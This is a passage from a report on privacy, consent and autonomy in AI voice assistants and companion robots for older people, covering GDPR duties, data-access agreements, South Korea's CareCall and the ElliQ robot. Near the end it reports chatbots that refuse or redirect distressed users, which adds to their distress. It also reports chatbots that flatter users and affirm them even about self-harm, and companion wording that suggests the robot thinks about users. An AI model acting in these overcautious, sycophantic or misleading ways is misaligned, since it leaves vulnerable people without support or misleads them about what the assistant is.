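Few people were affected, because the option was available only in English on three device models in the United States, and Amazon said under 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon switched those who still had it to "Don't save recordings". Jackson (2025) explains in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that their speech would then go to the cloud and Amazon would delete the recording after processing it. The change also disabled voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking.

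Low use is a fair commercial reason to drop a feature, though an option that most customers can't select will never be popular. The concern for a care organisation is that a software change sent owners' voices somewhere else even though they had kept the same speaker in the same place. If a buyer chooses a device for its home processing, the purchase contract should guarantee that feature for a fixed number of years and provide a refund if the maker withdraws it. The assistant should also treat such a change as a new use of data and ask for consent again.

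### What European law requires

The GDPR requires controllers to keep identifiable data no longer than necessary for its purpose, but it sets no fixed storage periods. The possibility that data might be useful one day isn't a sufficient reason to keep it.

Controllers and processors must take security measures that fit the risk. The law's examples include encrypting data, keeping identifiers separate, restoring data after a failure and testing the measures regularly. Security therefore includes preventing loss, so a fault that wipes a woman's medicine schedule is a data breach even if no stranger has seen it. The controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. Northside should do this by letter and phone, since someone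 may have broken into the speaker.

Data protection by design means building these safeguards in from the start, and data protection by default means that the original settings collect, keep and share only what each purpose needs. Storing every recording forever by default would be very hard to defend under this rule. The duty falls on the controller, and a maker that only sells the device may not be one. A municipality that buys 500 speakers should write the storage periods into its call for bids, because it will be accountable for them later.

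Before starting any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. In it, the controller describes the planned use and its purpose, judges whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. European regulators have published nine criteria for identifying high risk, and in most cases meeting two is enough to require an assessment. An assistant that scores the health of frail people meets at least three, because it evaluates people, uses sensitive data and concerns a vulnerable group. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

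The law also requires controllers to ask the people affected for their views where appropriate, which would be a good time to ask older people about storage. People can still file an assessment and forget it. Northside could reduce that risk by turning each measure into a test, such as the search for the wheelbarrow, and repeating the test after every major update.

### After a death

The GDPR protects living people and lets each country make its own rules about the dead. Denmark, for instance, applies its data protection rules for ten years after a death, while France lets people leave instructions about their data. But the transcripts also contain information about Anna and the neighbours, whom the GDPR still protects because they are alive.

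After her death, relatives may want the recordings, especially if they have few others of her voice. But she may have told the assistant things that she kept from her family, like the New Yorker who asked her Echo questions so that her relatives wouldn't judge her. The simplest approach is to ask her while she is alive whether the memory notes and any saved recordings should go to a named person or be deleted. If she hasn't answered, Northside should delete them after a short period, perhaps three months, and should not give them to a relative just because they ask. It may have to keep certain records longer, for example if the family disputes whether an alert failed on the night she died.

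Somebody also has to tell the company that the user has died, or the account may stay open. Amazon deletes one kind of data, the voice ID, if it hasn't recognised the voice for three years, according to the British version of its *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*. A care organisation will usually know of the death much sooner, and can close the account during the visit to collect the speaker.

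### If the maker closes

If a device's maker goes bankrupt, an older person can lose both the use of the device and control over her data. Reminders that depend on the maker's server may stop when it shuts down. The company may also sell the data, which may be one of its few remaining valuable assets. The buyer would also have to follow the GDPR, but she can't easily find out who now holds her conversations, let alone object.

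The contract can prevent some of this. When a processor's work ends, the GDPR already requires it to delete or return the data, as the controller chooses. Northside can also require 90 days' notice, a copy of the memory notes in a format that another assistant can read, and written proof that the data and its backups have been deleted. A bankrupt company may not keep these promises, so Northside should hold the encryption keys itself and regularly save its own copy of the medicine schedule.

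Open models help here too, because no company can switch off a model the hospital has already downloaded. The hospital would still need the software that connects the model to the speaker. The maker can deposit that code with a third party, which releases it if the company closes. Someone would still have to install and maintain it, so Northside also needs a simpler plan for the first morning without the service, such as a list of clients to phone about their medicines.

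## Who may see the data, and how is that agreed?

Even if Northside secures its servers well, Anna may still be able to read what her mother says to the speaker, because Anna set it up. Her account password lets her look up past requests and usually play any saved recordings. Her mother never agreed to this. Anna may not have planned to read anything when she created the account, which the speaker needed to work.

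Changing the password may not keep Anna out, because she can reset it if the account still lists her phone number for recovery, and a phone that is already logged in may stay logged in. It's better to separate looking after the device from reading what it holds. Anna could have a helper's login that lets her repair the Wi-Fi connection, turn up the volume and add reminders, but doesn't show her any conversations. A tester can check this by logging in as a helper and trying to open yesterday's chat. Even a list of reminders can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, so Anna's mother should be able to hide some of them.

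People can also get at the data by voice. If an assistant with a memory answers "What did I tell you yesterday?" without checking who is asking, a visiting neighbour can find out what the user said. The assistant could ask for a short spoken code before it repeats anything about health or feelings. Users who would forget a code may prefer an assistant that never reads such things aloud. Users should also be able to ask "Who has looked at my information this week?" and hear the names from the access log.

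### What a data-access agreement has to state

A data-access agreement is a written arrangement on who may see which data, for what purpose, for how long, and how that permission ends. The older person's consent allows the sharing, and the agreement records what the recipients promise in return. For one message to one relative, it can fit on a single page:

| What the agreement states | Example: the weekly message about sleep |
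|---|---|
| Parties | Anna's mother, Anna and Northside Home Care |
| Type of information | How well her mother slept |
| Purpose | To let Anna know when her mother might like some help |
| Level of detail | A one-line summary, without her mother's own words |
| Duration | Until her mother ends it; Northside deletes each line after three months |
| Onward sharing | Anna shows the messages to nobody else, including her brother, unless her mother agrees |
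| Review date | Every three months, together with her mother's other permissions |
| Withdrawal | Her mother says "stop telling Anna" or phones Northside, and the messages stop |
| After a breach | Northside phones and writes to her mother, explains what got out, and pauses the messages until it has fixed the fault |

The purpose matters because, without it, Anna could save records of a year of bad nights and use them to argue for moving her mother to a nursing home.

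The level of detail is the easiest part to get wrong, because the same bad night can reach Anna in four forms. A recording could let her hear her mother crying. A transcript could let her read her mother's words, including any complaints about Anna. A summary would contain only the number of bad nights, and an alert only a request to phone. Northside can choose between them by asking what Anna would do differently if she knew more. If she would phone her mother in every case, the alert is enough.

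### Contracts under European law

Anna's promise is hard to enforce. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so it probably doesn't apply to a daughter who reads a message about her mother. Northside protects Anna's mother mainly by not sending Anna anything she shouldn't have.

Organisations have firmer duties. If Northside is the controller and the speaker's maker is its processor, the GDPR requires a binding contract between them. The contract has to set out what the processing is for, how long it lasts, which types of data it involves and whose data they are. The maker must also agree to:

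- use the data only on Northside's documented instructions
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure
- help Northside when someone asks to see, correct or delete her data
- help with breaches and impact assessments
- delete or return the data at the end
- let Northside check that it does all this

The maker may rent servers from one company and buy speech recognition from another. It needs Northside's written authorisation to use these subcontractors, must impose the same duties on them, and remains liable to Northside if they fail to meet those duties. Northside should ask for a list of these companies and the data each one receives, because an older woman who agrees to share her data with "the maker" could otherwise be sharing it with several firms she has never heard of.

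A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". Northside could set a 24-hour deadline in the contract so that it can warn its clients quickly.

Two organisations are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data, for example if the municipality and Northside design the service jointly. They must agree who does what, such as who answers deletion requests, and make the main points of that agreement available to the people concerned. Anna's mother can still exercise her rights against either of them. Her family doctor is normally a separate controller, so the maker's contract with Northside no longer applies to a score once it is in the doctor's files.

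### The gap in American health privacy law

In the United States, the main federal health privacy rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They apply to health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. If a hospital hands out an assistant and pays its maker to process patients' answers, the maker has to sign a contract and follow the rules. If Anna buys the same assistant in a shop and her mother gives it the same answers, HIPAA normally doesn't apply. HIPAA also stops protecting a copy of medical records once the patient has asked her doctor to send it to an ordinary consumer app.

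Other laws fill part of this gap. The FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and one of its rules requires makers of certain health apps and devices outside HIPAA to tell users about breaches. Some states have gone further, including Washington, which has a law on consumer health data. But an older person can't easily tell which of these laws protect her. A care organisation that buys the devices can reduce the uncertainty by writing the protections it wants into its contract with the maker.

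### Who sees what?

Suppose Anna's mother lives alone and gets home care from Northside, and the municipality pays for her speaker. Northside could propose these answers and go through them with her:

| | Anna | Her doctor | Northside's nurse | The maker | The municipality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood score | No | Only if she asks the nurse to pass it on | The trend, if she has agreed to scoring | No | No |
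| Transcript | No | No | Only the phrase behind a score | One conversation, to repair a fault, if she agrees | No |
| Missed check-in | If nobody answers when Northside phones | No | At once | Only whether the device works | A monthly total without names |
| Medication answers | Only if she wants Anna to help | A summary before an appointment | Yes | No | No |

Anna doesn't see the mood score because it is a guess by software about something her mother didn't choose to say. If Anna starts asking her mother why she was low on Tuesday, her mother may put on a cheerful voice for the speaker, and the score will then be useless to the nurse as well. Anna may well object that she knows her mother better than any nurse does, and that a phone call from her might do more good. Her mother could ask for that call without sharing the score by telling the assistant, "Ask Anna to ring me."

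The maker has good reason to want transcripts, because invented test sentences may not reproduce a fault that occurs only with one person's dialect or stammer. But one transcript can contain both a question about the weather and an answer about incontinence. Most of the New Yorkers in the card-sorting study accepted Amazon receiving their questions but not their health answers. It therefore seems reasonable to let a named technician see one conversation after Anna's mother has heard which one it is, and to delete the copy after the repair.

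The municipality could use the names of people who miss check-ins to offer them visits, or to take back speakers that seem to go unused. It needs only totals to judge whether the service is worth paying for. In a village with three users, even a total may reveal who they are, so Northside should give no figure for such a small group. If the municipality provides the care itself, its welfare officers do the nurse's job and need to see the same data she would.

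### Where older people and relatives differ

Anna would probably allow more access in her own column than her mother would. Tian, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored and Cared for at Home?*, interviewed 27 older people, 17 family caregivers and 23 professional caregivers in German-speaking Switzerland about wearable devices, home sensors and robots. Most of the family caregivers found it acceptable for relatives to see the data, though one called it "a grey zone". An older person living at home objected to a watch that would show the children where its wearer was, saying "it's none of their business where I want to go."

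The views of family caregivers and older people overlapped. Around half of the caregivers worried that sensors would embarrass the person they cared for, whether strangers or the person's own children were watching, and some older people thought nobody would find their data interesting. Participants would generally share data with doctors, professional caregivers and relatives they got on with, but not with insurers, banks or private companies. An app with a single permission for "family" doesn't allow for this, because it gives a trusted daughter and an estranged son the same access. Participants also would not let a device collect conversations between people, which is a good reason to set stricter rules for transcripts than for missed check-ins.

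These interviews come from the same Swiss project that Felber and colleagues used, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The interviewers showed pictures of the devices and a video of one robot. Just over half of the older people lived in nursing homes or assisted living. Tian and colleagues give few exact counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Wong, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, worked with people whose situation was closer to that of Anna and her mother. They asked six homebound older Americans with experience of depression, and seven family caregivers of such people, to write dialogues with an imaginary voice assistant. Each person did this alone with a researcher in a 90-minute video call, so the older people could speak without a relative listening. But the caregivers weren't related to the older participants, so the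 study can't show where a particular mother and daughter disagree. The study was mainly about how human the assistant should seem. Wong and colleagues also expected from the start that the assistant would help caregivers monitor health at home, which an older person might want to refuse.

Berridge's interviews with mothers and their own children are better evidence on this point. The children liked monitoring more than their mothers did. Northside could similarly ask Anna and her mother to fill in separate copies of the access table. If their answers differ, the nurse can explain Anna's reasons to her mother, who should then decide.

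### CareCall in South Korea

In South Korea, public workers can hear entire conversations between an AI and people who live alone. CareCall, made by the internet company Naver, phones people once or twice a week and chats with them for two or three minutes. After each call, software rates their meals, sleep, general health, exercise and trips out as positive, negative or unknown. It also flags possible emergencies, such as chest pain. The workers see the results on a dashboard and can play the recording.

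The service started in a district of Busan in November 2021 and reached about 6,000 people by October 2022. Naver (2026) says it supports local governments across the country, including in Seoul, Daegu and Incheon. The Japanese city of Izumo introduced it in June 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

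Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, studied a pilot with 301 people in Seoul. They observed workshops with 14 users and interviewed five users, five of the workers who monitored the calls, and ten developers. The users were mostly men in their fifties and sixties, much younger than Anna's mother. These users had missed few calls, and the city government ran the workshops, so people who disliked the service had little chance to be heard.

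Each of the five workers monitored between 20 and 28 people. One thought phoning 26 people twice a week herself would be exhausting. The recordings also gave the workers more detail than the ratings could, such as who spent most of the day in bed. Two workers learned from conversations that someone had been in hospital, and phoned to ask what had happened.

But the workers often couldn't act on what they heard. Users asked the AI for free lunches, for someone to go with them to the doctor, and for money to pay for treatment. The Seoul workers were part-time staff outside the welfare department, so they could only pass these requests on. In some other municipalities, welfare officers did the monitoring and could sign people up for meals. People in Seoul gave up as much privacy but got less help. An organisation that decides who may listen should therefore also ask what that person can do about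 a problem.

### What memory did to disclosure

The first version of CareCall carried nothing over from one call to the next, and some users felt that they were talking to a stranger every week. In September 2022, Naver added long-term memory. The system now updates its notes on the person's health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited after each call, so that it can ask "How does your leg feel?" in the next call.

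Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 576 calls to 66 people whose version of the service had long-term memory with 676 calls to 81 people whose version did not. All the calls came from people's first ten weeks with the service.

| What people did | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gave details of a health problem | 59% of calls | 27% |
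| Gave details of treatment | 32% | 13% |
| Gave details of physical activity | 12% | 22% |
| Expressed appreciation | 88% | 50% |

People using the version with memory talked more about health and less about exercise, probably because each call had a limited number of turns and the memory steered the conversation towards illness. Within that group, people gave more details as the AI referred to earlier calls more often.

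The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of memory. Jo and colleagues left out 27 users of the memory version because it had never referred back to anything they said. They may well have said little about themselves, and the other group had no such filter. The groups also used CareCall in different months of 2022. Ten weeks is short as well. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most studies of AI for mental health are brief, and that in the few with follow-ups, earlier improvements shrank or disappeared.

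Even so, individual calls suggest that memory can lead someone to reveal more. One man complained in his fourth call that CareCall was an answering machine. In the sixth, it asked about his back pain and he began to say more. In the ninth, he mentioned taking psychiatric medication. Public officers in his area monitored the recordings. He had agreed to the collection of health information when he joined, but he couldn't have known then what he would later tell a system that remembered his back pain. Adding memory should therefore require new consent. The assistant should also occasionally remind people that officers can hear the calls, so that they can choose what to disclose, although some would then say less.

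An AI's memory can also make people hold back. Jo and colleagues interviewed nine CareCall users aged 61 to 81, and several found its questions comforting. But one man thought it too personal when CareCall asked which medication he took, so he usually answered that he was doing all right. He would have accepted being asked whether he had taken his medication, as long as the question didn't name it. He would probably have answered more honestly if CareCall had remembered less detail.

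Jo and colleagues see a conflict between privacy and monitoring, because officers may miss a serious illness if users can delete their history. The risk is real, but the organisation can reduce it by keeping the assistant's memory separate from the officers' records. When a woman says "Forget about my heart," the assistant could stop mentioning it and ask whether she also wants to withdraw what the officer knows. If she says yes, the officer can explain the risk, but should delete the information if she still wants that.

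### The case for wider access

Supporters of wider access argue that when more people can see the data, help comes earlier and caregivers are under less strain. Some people living alone want this too. One CareCall user, afraid of dying alone, had signed up for check-up calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church.

The most ambitious study, conducted by Yonsei University and published by Naver, compares regions with and without CareCall and reports a 44.2% effect on solitary deaths among people aged 60 and over. The summary describes this as a reduction, but according to the main text, the rate rose less in regions with CareCall than in those without it. Regions that adopted the service may have introduced other help for isolated people at the same time.

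The study also estimates that CareCall was worth about 14.4 billion won to the institutions surveyed and the people they serve. The largest part of this is for preventing suicides and solitary deaths. That part is far too high because the study counts every detected risk as a death avoided. The time staff saved on phone calls was worth about 15 million won, or about 840 hours at the study's rate of 17,842 won an hour.

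Claims about staffing also depend on what the staff do. In the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *AIを活用した高齢者の見守り電話サービス*, an entry in a public contest, Naver Cloud Japan states that check-up calls to 10,000 people can be made by 5 staff instead of 100. In the Seoul pilot, 14 part-time workers monitored 301 people, a ratio that would require about 465 workers for 10,000. A permanent service might employ fewer people, and the pilot's workers also listened to recordings and followed up problems. But that work is how access to the data leads to help, and it is still needed when software makes the calls.

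Wider access may also lead relatives to visit less. Jo and colleagues warn that this could happen if monitoring reassures families that an older person is safe. Anna might feel less strain but stop visiting her mother on Sundays.

To help early, someone usually needs to know that something is wrong, and often little more. A municipality could let officers see missed calls and emergency flags for everyone who joins, and open a recording only after a flag or at the person's request. The workers in Seoul could fairly object that they learned things from whole conversations that five ratings could easily have missed. The municipality could therefore let each person choose whether officers may hear every call or only flagged ones. It should explain that the software can overlook a problem, so help may come later under the second option.

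## When may the assistant prompt, persuade or raise an alarm?

An assistant can interfere with someone's life without sharing any data. If it tells Anna's mother three times before noon to drink water, her privacy is intact, but she has a little less say over her morning. Protecting autonomy therefore needs requirements on what the assistant does, and these should get stricter the more it intrudes.

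### From answering to calling for help

| What the assistant does | Example | What permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Tells her when the chemist closes | Her question |
| Reminds | "It's time for your tablets." | Her request for that reminder, at times she has chosen |
| Suggests | "It's dry outside. Would you like a walk?" | Her agreement that it may speak first, with quiet hours and a daily limit |
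| Persuades | "You slept well after your last walk. Shall we try ten minutes?" | Her agreement to the goal and to encouragement towards it |
| Reports to others | Tells Anna how her mother slept | Consent that names the recipient and the information |
| Calls for help | Phones Northside when she doesn't respond | An arrangement, made in advance, about when it calls and whom |

Permission for one row doesn't cover the rows below it. A woman who asks for a reminder to take her tablets hasn't agreed to let the assistant tell a nurse when she ignores one. The rows are ordered by how much control the assistant takes from her, not by how much harm it does. A call for help may save her life, but it can also bring strangers into her home. If she shouts "Phone Anna!", the assistant needs no other permission to make the call.

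Suggesting and persuading can sound the same until the older person says no. The assistant is persuading if it then tries again with a better reason or at a better moment, instead of dropping the suggestion. A tester can check for this by refusing a suggested walk and seeing whether the assistant proposes it again that day in other words.

An cites research in which many older people preferred an assistant that only responds, because it let them decide whether to use it. Some liked exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. A participant in another study cared how reports would describe her: "I'd like agents to tell whoever that I'm a happy person." Northside can't promise to report that an unhappy woman is happy, but the assistant could read each report to her before sending it and let her correct or stop it.

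No arrangement covers every emergency. European law allows an organisation to use someone's data to protect her life when she can't consent, so Northside may phone an ambulance for an unconscious woman who never discussed the matter. It would be hard to use the same rule to justify months of monitoring in case she falls.

### When the assistant speaks first

The best-documented assistant that starts conversations is ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It looks like a small reading lamp beside a tablet, and has a camera and a microphone. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) reports that before speaking, the software calculates an "availability score" from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely the person is to respond. If the score is high, ElliQ talks. If it is slightly lower, the robot may shift on the table or pulse its light instead.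 The software then ranks a few dozen goals, such as drinking enough or contacting other people, and chooses one, along with personal memories, to open the conversation.

The company's co-founder, Dor Skuler, gave investors an example in which ElliQ recalls the user's stomach ache and her worry about a friend, then offers coffee or breathing exercises. On the scale above, this is persuasion, because it uses what she confided to make her more likely to accept. A good friend might do the same, but ElliQ has a ranked list of goals for her, which a friend usually doesn't.

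The score is also the wrong measure for protecting autonomy, because a polite or lonely person may respond to almost any prompt, even an unwanted one. Quiet hours that she sets herself are better evidence of her wishes than a prediction. If she says "not now", the assistant should stay silent for a fixed period.

Intuition Robotics has published a code of ethics that addresses some of this. According to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), when a caregiver proposes a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees. Health professionals she has connected to ElliQ can set some goals directly, such as medication instructions. In the code, the company also promises to limit how often the robot approaches her each day, but gives no number, and says her wishes will govern unprompted recommendations only "when possible". Two of the paper's seven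 authors, including Skuler, work for the company. The paper analyses what the company intends and doesn't test whether the robot follows the code.

Users react to prompts differently. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, report that prompts several times a day surprised or annoyed some people. They found the robot most suitable for people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such prompts rude, patronising or a threat to their independence. A developer could start with one or two prompts a day and let the user ask for more.

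### ElliQ in New York State

In May 2022, New York State announced that it would give residents more than 800 of the robots (WAMC, *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*, 2023). In August 2023, ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) described a year-long pilot with more than 800 people and a "95% reduction in loneliness". But the following month, Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 of the planned 834 people had received a robot.

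The 95% figure comes from 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent and colleagues. It probably means that 95% of them reported feeling at least somewhat less lonely, not that their loneliness had almost disappeared. Someone who went from very lonely to fairly lonely could be included.

Broadbent and colleagues give more detail on an overlapping survey of users in 15 programmes across the United States and Canada. Of 278 people approached, 173 answered. Eighty per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people. For what appears to be the same survey, Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* reports reduced loneliness for 95.9%. The company may have also counted weaker answers. For example, including "somewhat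 better" answers to Broadbent and colleagues' question on quality of life raises the figure from 74% to 90%.

The robot presented the questionnaire, so some people may have been too polite to say it hadn't helped. The people who answered had also used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share who did would fall from 80% of those who answered to about 50% of everyone approached. Even this worst case leaves out anyone who gave the robot back in the first month.

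*CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) quotes the lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent, as saying that the study was "primarily run by the company itself". Skuler and a colleague from the company are among the paper's authors. The article also mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes no control group and calls for randomised trials. Without a similar group of people who have no robot, nobody can tell how much of the change came from ElliQ. Grief may ease over several months anyway, and people who receive a free robot may also get more calls and visits from the agency that supplied it.

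Baycrest's registry entry, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults*, describes a better comparison, a trial that randomly assigns people living alone to receive ElliQ at once or after a wait. Baycrest has since listed the trial as completed, and its results would be more useful than another satisfaction survey.

Trials of other robots make some benefit plausible. Murayama and Takase (2025) conclude from a randomised trial that social robots can reduce loneliness among older people living in the community. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the half who got an AI care robot. But the review also covers a study of another robot, Hyodol, in which apparent improvements were not statistically significant.

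People who dislike ElliQ are harder to find in surveys of its users. Kang, Kim and Pelish (2026), in *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*, interviewed nine people who had received one from a local Office for the Aging. The interviewees found it helpful for loneliness but not for physical health. Two had returned it because of drawbacks such as privacy concerns. Nine people are too few to estimate how often users return it, especially as the office passed on only the names of those who agreed.

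### The late walk in numbers

Fortune also reports that one New York woman fell in her TV room and called out, and ElliQ phoned her neighbour and then her daughter. She had asked for help, but a walk that takes too long is harder to interpret, as when Ms. A spent an extra hour in front of the stairs.

Suppose Anna's mother goes out once a day. In this example, which uses invented rates, she comes home late for a harmless reason on 2% of outings and because she is in real trouble on 0.1%. If the assistant alerted Anna every time her mother was late, it would send about 7.3 false alarms and 0.365 real ones a year. Anna would get an alert about every seven weeks, and only about 5% of them would be real.

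Suppose the assistant asks her first, and she answers in 90% of the harmless cases. That leaves 0.73 harmless alerts a year plus the 0.365 real ones, or about 1.1 in total, a third of them real. For a service with 1,000 such clients, alerts fall from 21 a day to 3, so staff can take each one seriously.

| Rule | Alerts per year | Share that are real | Real cases missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
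| Alert on every late return | 7.7 | 5% | 0 |
| Ask first; she answers in 90% of harmless cases | 1.1 | 33% | 0 |
| Ask first; she answers in only 50% of harmless cases | 4.0 | 9% | 0 |
| Ask first; 90% answer, but one in five people in trouble says she is fine | 1.0 | 29% | 0.07 |

The third row shows why the question has to reach her. A speaker in the kitchen can't ask a woman who is sitting at the bottom of the stairs outside, so she has to carry a phone or wear a device. If the assistant waits ten minutes for an answer, help also comes ten minutes later, so she should agree to that delay in advance.

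### When she says she is fine

The last row of the table is the most troubling. For one person, 0.07 missed emergencies a year is about one every 14 years, but for 1,000 clients it is 73 a year. A client who needs help might say "I'm fine" because she is embarrassed or fears that another fall will mean a nursing home. She might be confused after hitting her head, or someone threatening might be beside her. The speech recognition software could also get her short answer wrong.

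If the assistant alerts someone even when she says "I'm fine", there is little reason to ask her. If she notices that her answer changes nothing, she may stop answering, and the number of alerts will rise back towards 7.7.

Wording the question better may help more than making the rule stricter. She may say yes to "Are you all right?" just to be polite. Asking "Shall I ring again in half an hour, or would you like someone to come now?" lets her accept a little help without admitting that anything is wrong. If she still isn't home after the half hour, the second call gives her another chance to answer.

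She can also decide in advance which evidence should outweigh her word. For example, she might agree that if her wearable detects a hard fall, someone from Northside will phone even if she says she is fine. The caller can notice slurred speech and ask where she is. She could also choose a harmless-sounding word that means "send someone", which might protect her from a threatening visitor, though people may forget it when frightened. If she has agreed to none of this and gives a clear answer, the assistant should accept it. Some emergencies will go unnoticed as a result, and Northside should tell her so when she signs up.

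### Safety and the right to take risks

Supporters of monitoring can make a good case based on autonomy. A woman who lies injured overnight may never live at home again, so an early alarm can protect years of later choices. She also can't decide anything while she is unconscious. An alarm doesn't forbid the walk, and may give her the confidence to take it. Anna also has a stake, because she would have to live with having ignored a warning.

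One argument for letting older people take risks is that nobody would propose such an alarm for a healthy woman of 40. Jan Worrell, the 85-year-old in Saslow's story, climbed mountains with a pickaxe at 40. She now weighs 85 pounds, has a spine bent by scoliosis, and hauls her shopping up 12 stairs to a house on the remote coast of Washington State. She told her doctor that one of her last goals was never to live anywhere else. A family that considered only the chance of a fall would move her. Statistics on falls wouldn't include what she would lose, such as the view she has watched for 20 years.

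Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that protecting an adult from every danger also takes away ordinary life. Monitoring can do this gradually, as relatives respond to each alert with a little more advice. In *An Accessible Multifunctional System to Support Safe and Independent Aging in Place*, Aldenhoven, Milton and colleagues (2025) argue that many care technologies put caregivers' needs first and treat older people as passive recipients of care.

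Worrell also drives to yoga and the shops, propped on three pillows so that she can see over the steering wheel. Her right to take risks is weaker here because her driving also endangers other people. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether a risk the person chose has turned into an emergency. Anna's mother, for example, chose to walk but not to spend the night on the stairs. An alarm can report that someone needs help without reporting how often she goes out or how slowly she walks. The system Aldenhoven and colleagues designed works somewhat like this. It offers fall detection and emergency calls, while the older person decides which health data to share. They tested reactions to it with 37 older people, caregivers and designers, so the study can't show whether it prevents harm.

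This doesn't help when Anna's mother understands the danger and refuses the alarm too. If she can make the decision and knows how long she might wait for help, her refusal should stand, even though Anna may feel that no sensible person would refuse. Northside can raise the subject again after a change, such as a fall, but not every time Anna worries.

### Warmth and attachment

When a firefighter delivered the robot ElliQ in 2023 and called it "her", Worrell corrected him: "It. Not her." Later, a storm cut the power, and the robot slumped forward and went dark. "She was just so lifeless that it broke my heart," Worrell told her yoga class. She grew attached to it even though she always knew it was a robot. Honesty requires telling people that they are talking to a machine, but this may do little to prevent dependence.

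Older people seem to want warmth from a chatbot more than human-likeness. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports on a study in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon woman as its avatar. Participants were more inclined to use it if they found its responses genuine or felt socially close to it, and less inclined if they found it more human-like. The study measured intentions after trying the chatbot, not later use, and the participants lived in the community but not necessarily alone. Still, it suggests that the Dutch panel's preference for empathy is compatible with the Welzijn.AI group's requirement of limited human-likeness.

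Kind wording can easily mislead people about what an assistant is. Intuition Robotics promises in its code never to deceive users about what ElliQ is, and Berlinger and colleagues say that the robot reminds people what it is if they seem confused. Yet it greeted Worrell by telling her it had been worried about going to the wrong house, and Skuler's example begins with the robot "thinking about" a stomach ache. The joke about the house probably fools nobody, but someone lonely may want to believe that ElliQ thinks about her between conversations. "Your stomach was bad on Tuesday. How is it today?" is just as kind and doesn't suggest that it does. A developer can keep a list of phrases the assistant must never use, such as "I missed you".

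Flattery is another risk. Skuler imagines ElliQ as a teenage granddaughter who is doting, slightly subservient and always optimistic. That character isn't well suited to disagreeing with someone who plans to stop taking her blood pressure tablets because she feels well. *Designing with Tensions* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites large analyses in which chatbots often affirmed people even in conversations about aggression or self-harm. Testers should tell the assistant things that are false or dangerous and count how often it agrees. They should also include complaints about relatives, because an assistant that always takes her side against Anna could slowly damage one of her few close relationships.

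Making an assistant more cautious can also hurt people. Shi and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77, six of them living alone, who had all used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. When a chatbot refused to continue or redirected them, some felt interrupted or less in control, and in some cases this added to their distress. The interviews included only people who already confided in AI, so others may feel differently. But someone who confides at two in the morning that life seems pointless may feel rejected if the assistant gives her a helpline number and then goes silent. The assistant should offer to connect her with a person and keep talking while she decides.

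A good companion is hard to tell from one that its user depends on too much. In ElliQ's early programmes, people interacted with the robot an average of 41 times a day. In New York the figure was over 30, and half of the use was for companionship, according to LeadingAge, an American association of care providers. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, analysed more than 100 relationships with the robot and found that most people confided in it as a close friend, a therapist or a life partner. The company presents these figures as a success, but they would look much the same if people were becoming dependent.

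A better measure would be how often she phones or sees other people before and after the robot arrives. It is encouraging that 56% felt ElliQ helped them connect with others, but the other 44% didn't agree. A programme also needs a plan for when it ends. A non-profit pays Worrell's subscription of about $700 a year as part of a pilot. Someone who has confided in a robot for two years should get months of notice before it goes, and visits from a person afterwards.

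### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort the person's behaviour or has that effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to (DLA Piper, 2025). *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of AI that targets older people with deceptive offers and scams. The ban might well cover a companion that pretended to be hurt until a lonely man bought expensive upgrades, but it would not cover one that nagged him to drink water.

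Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the Commission regards persuasion as lawful if the system is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and follows other laws. It is therefore up to developers and care organisations to enforce most of the scale at the start of this section.

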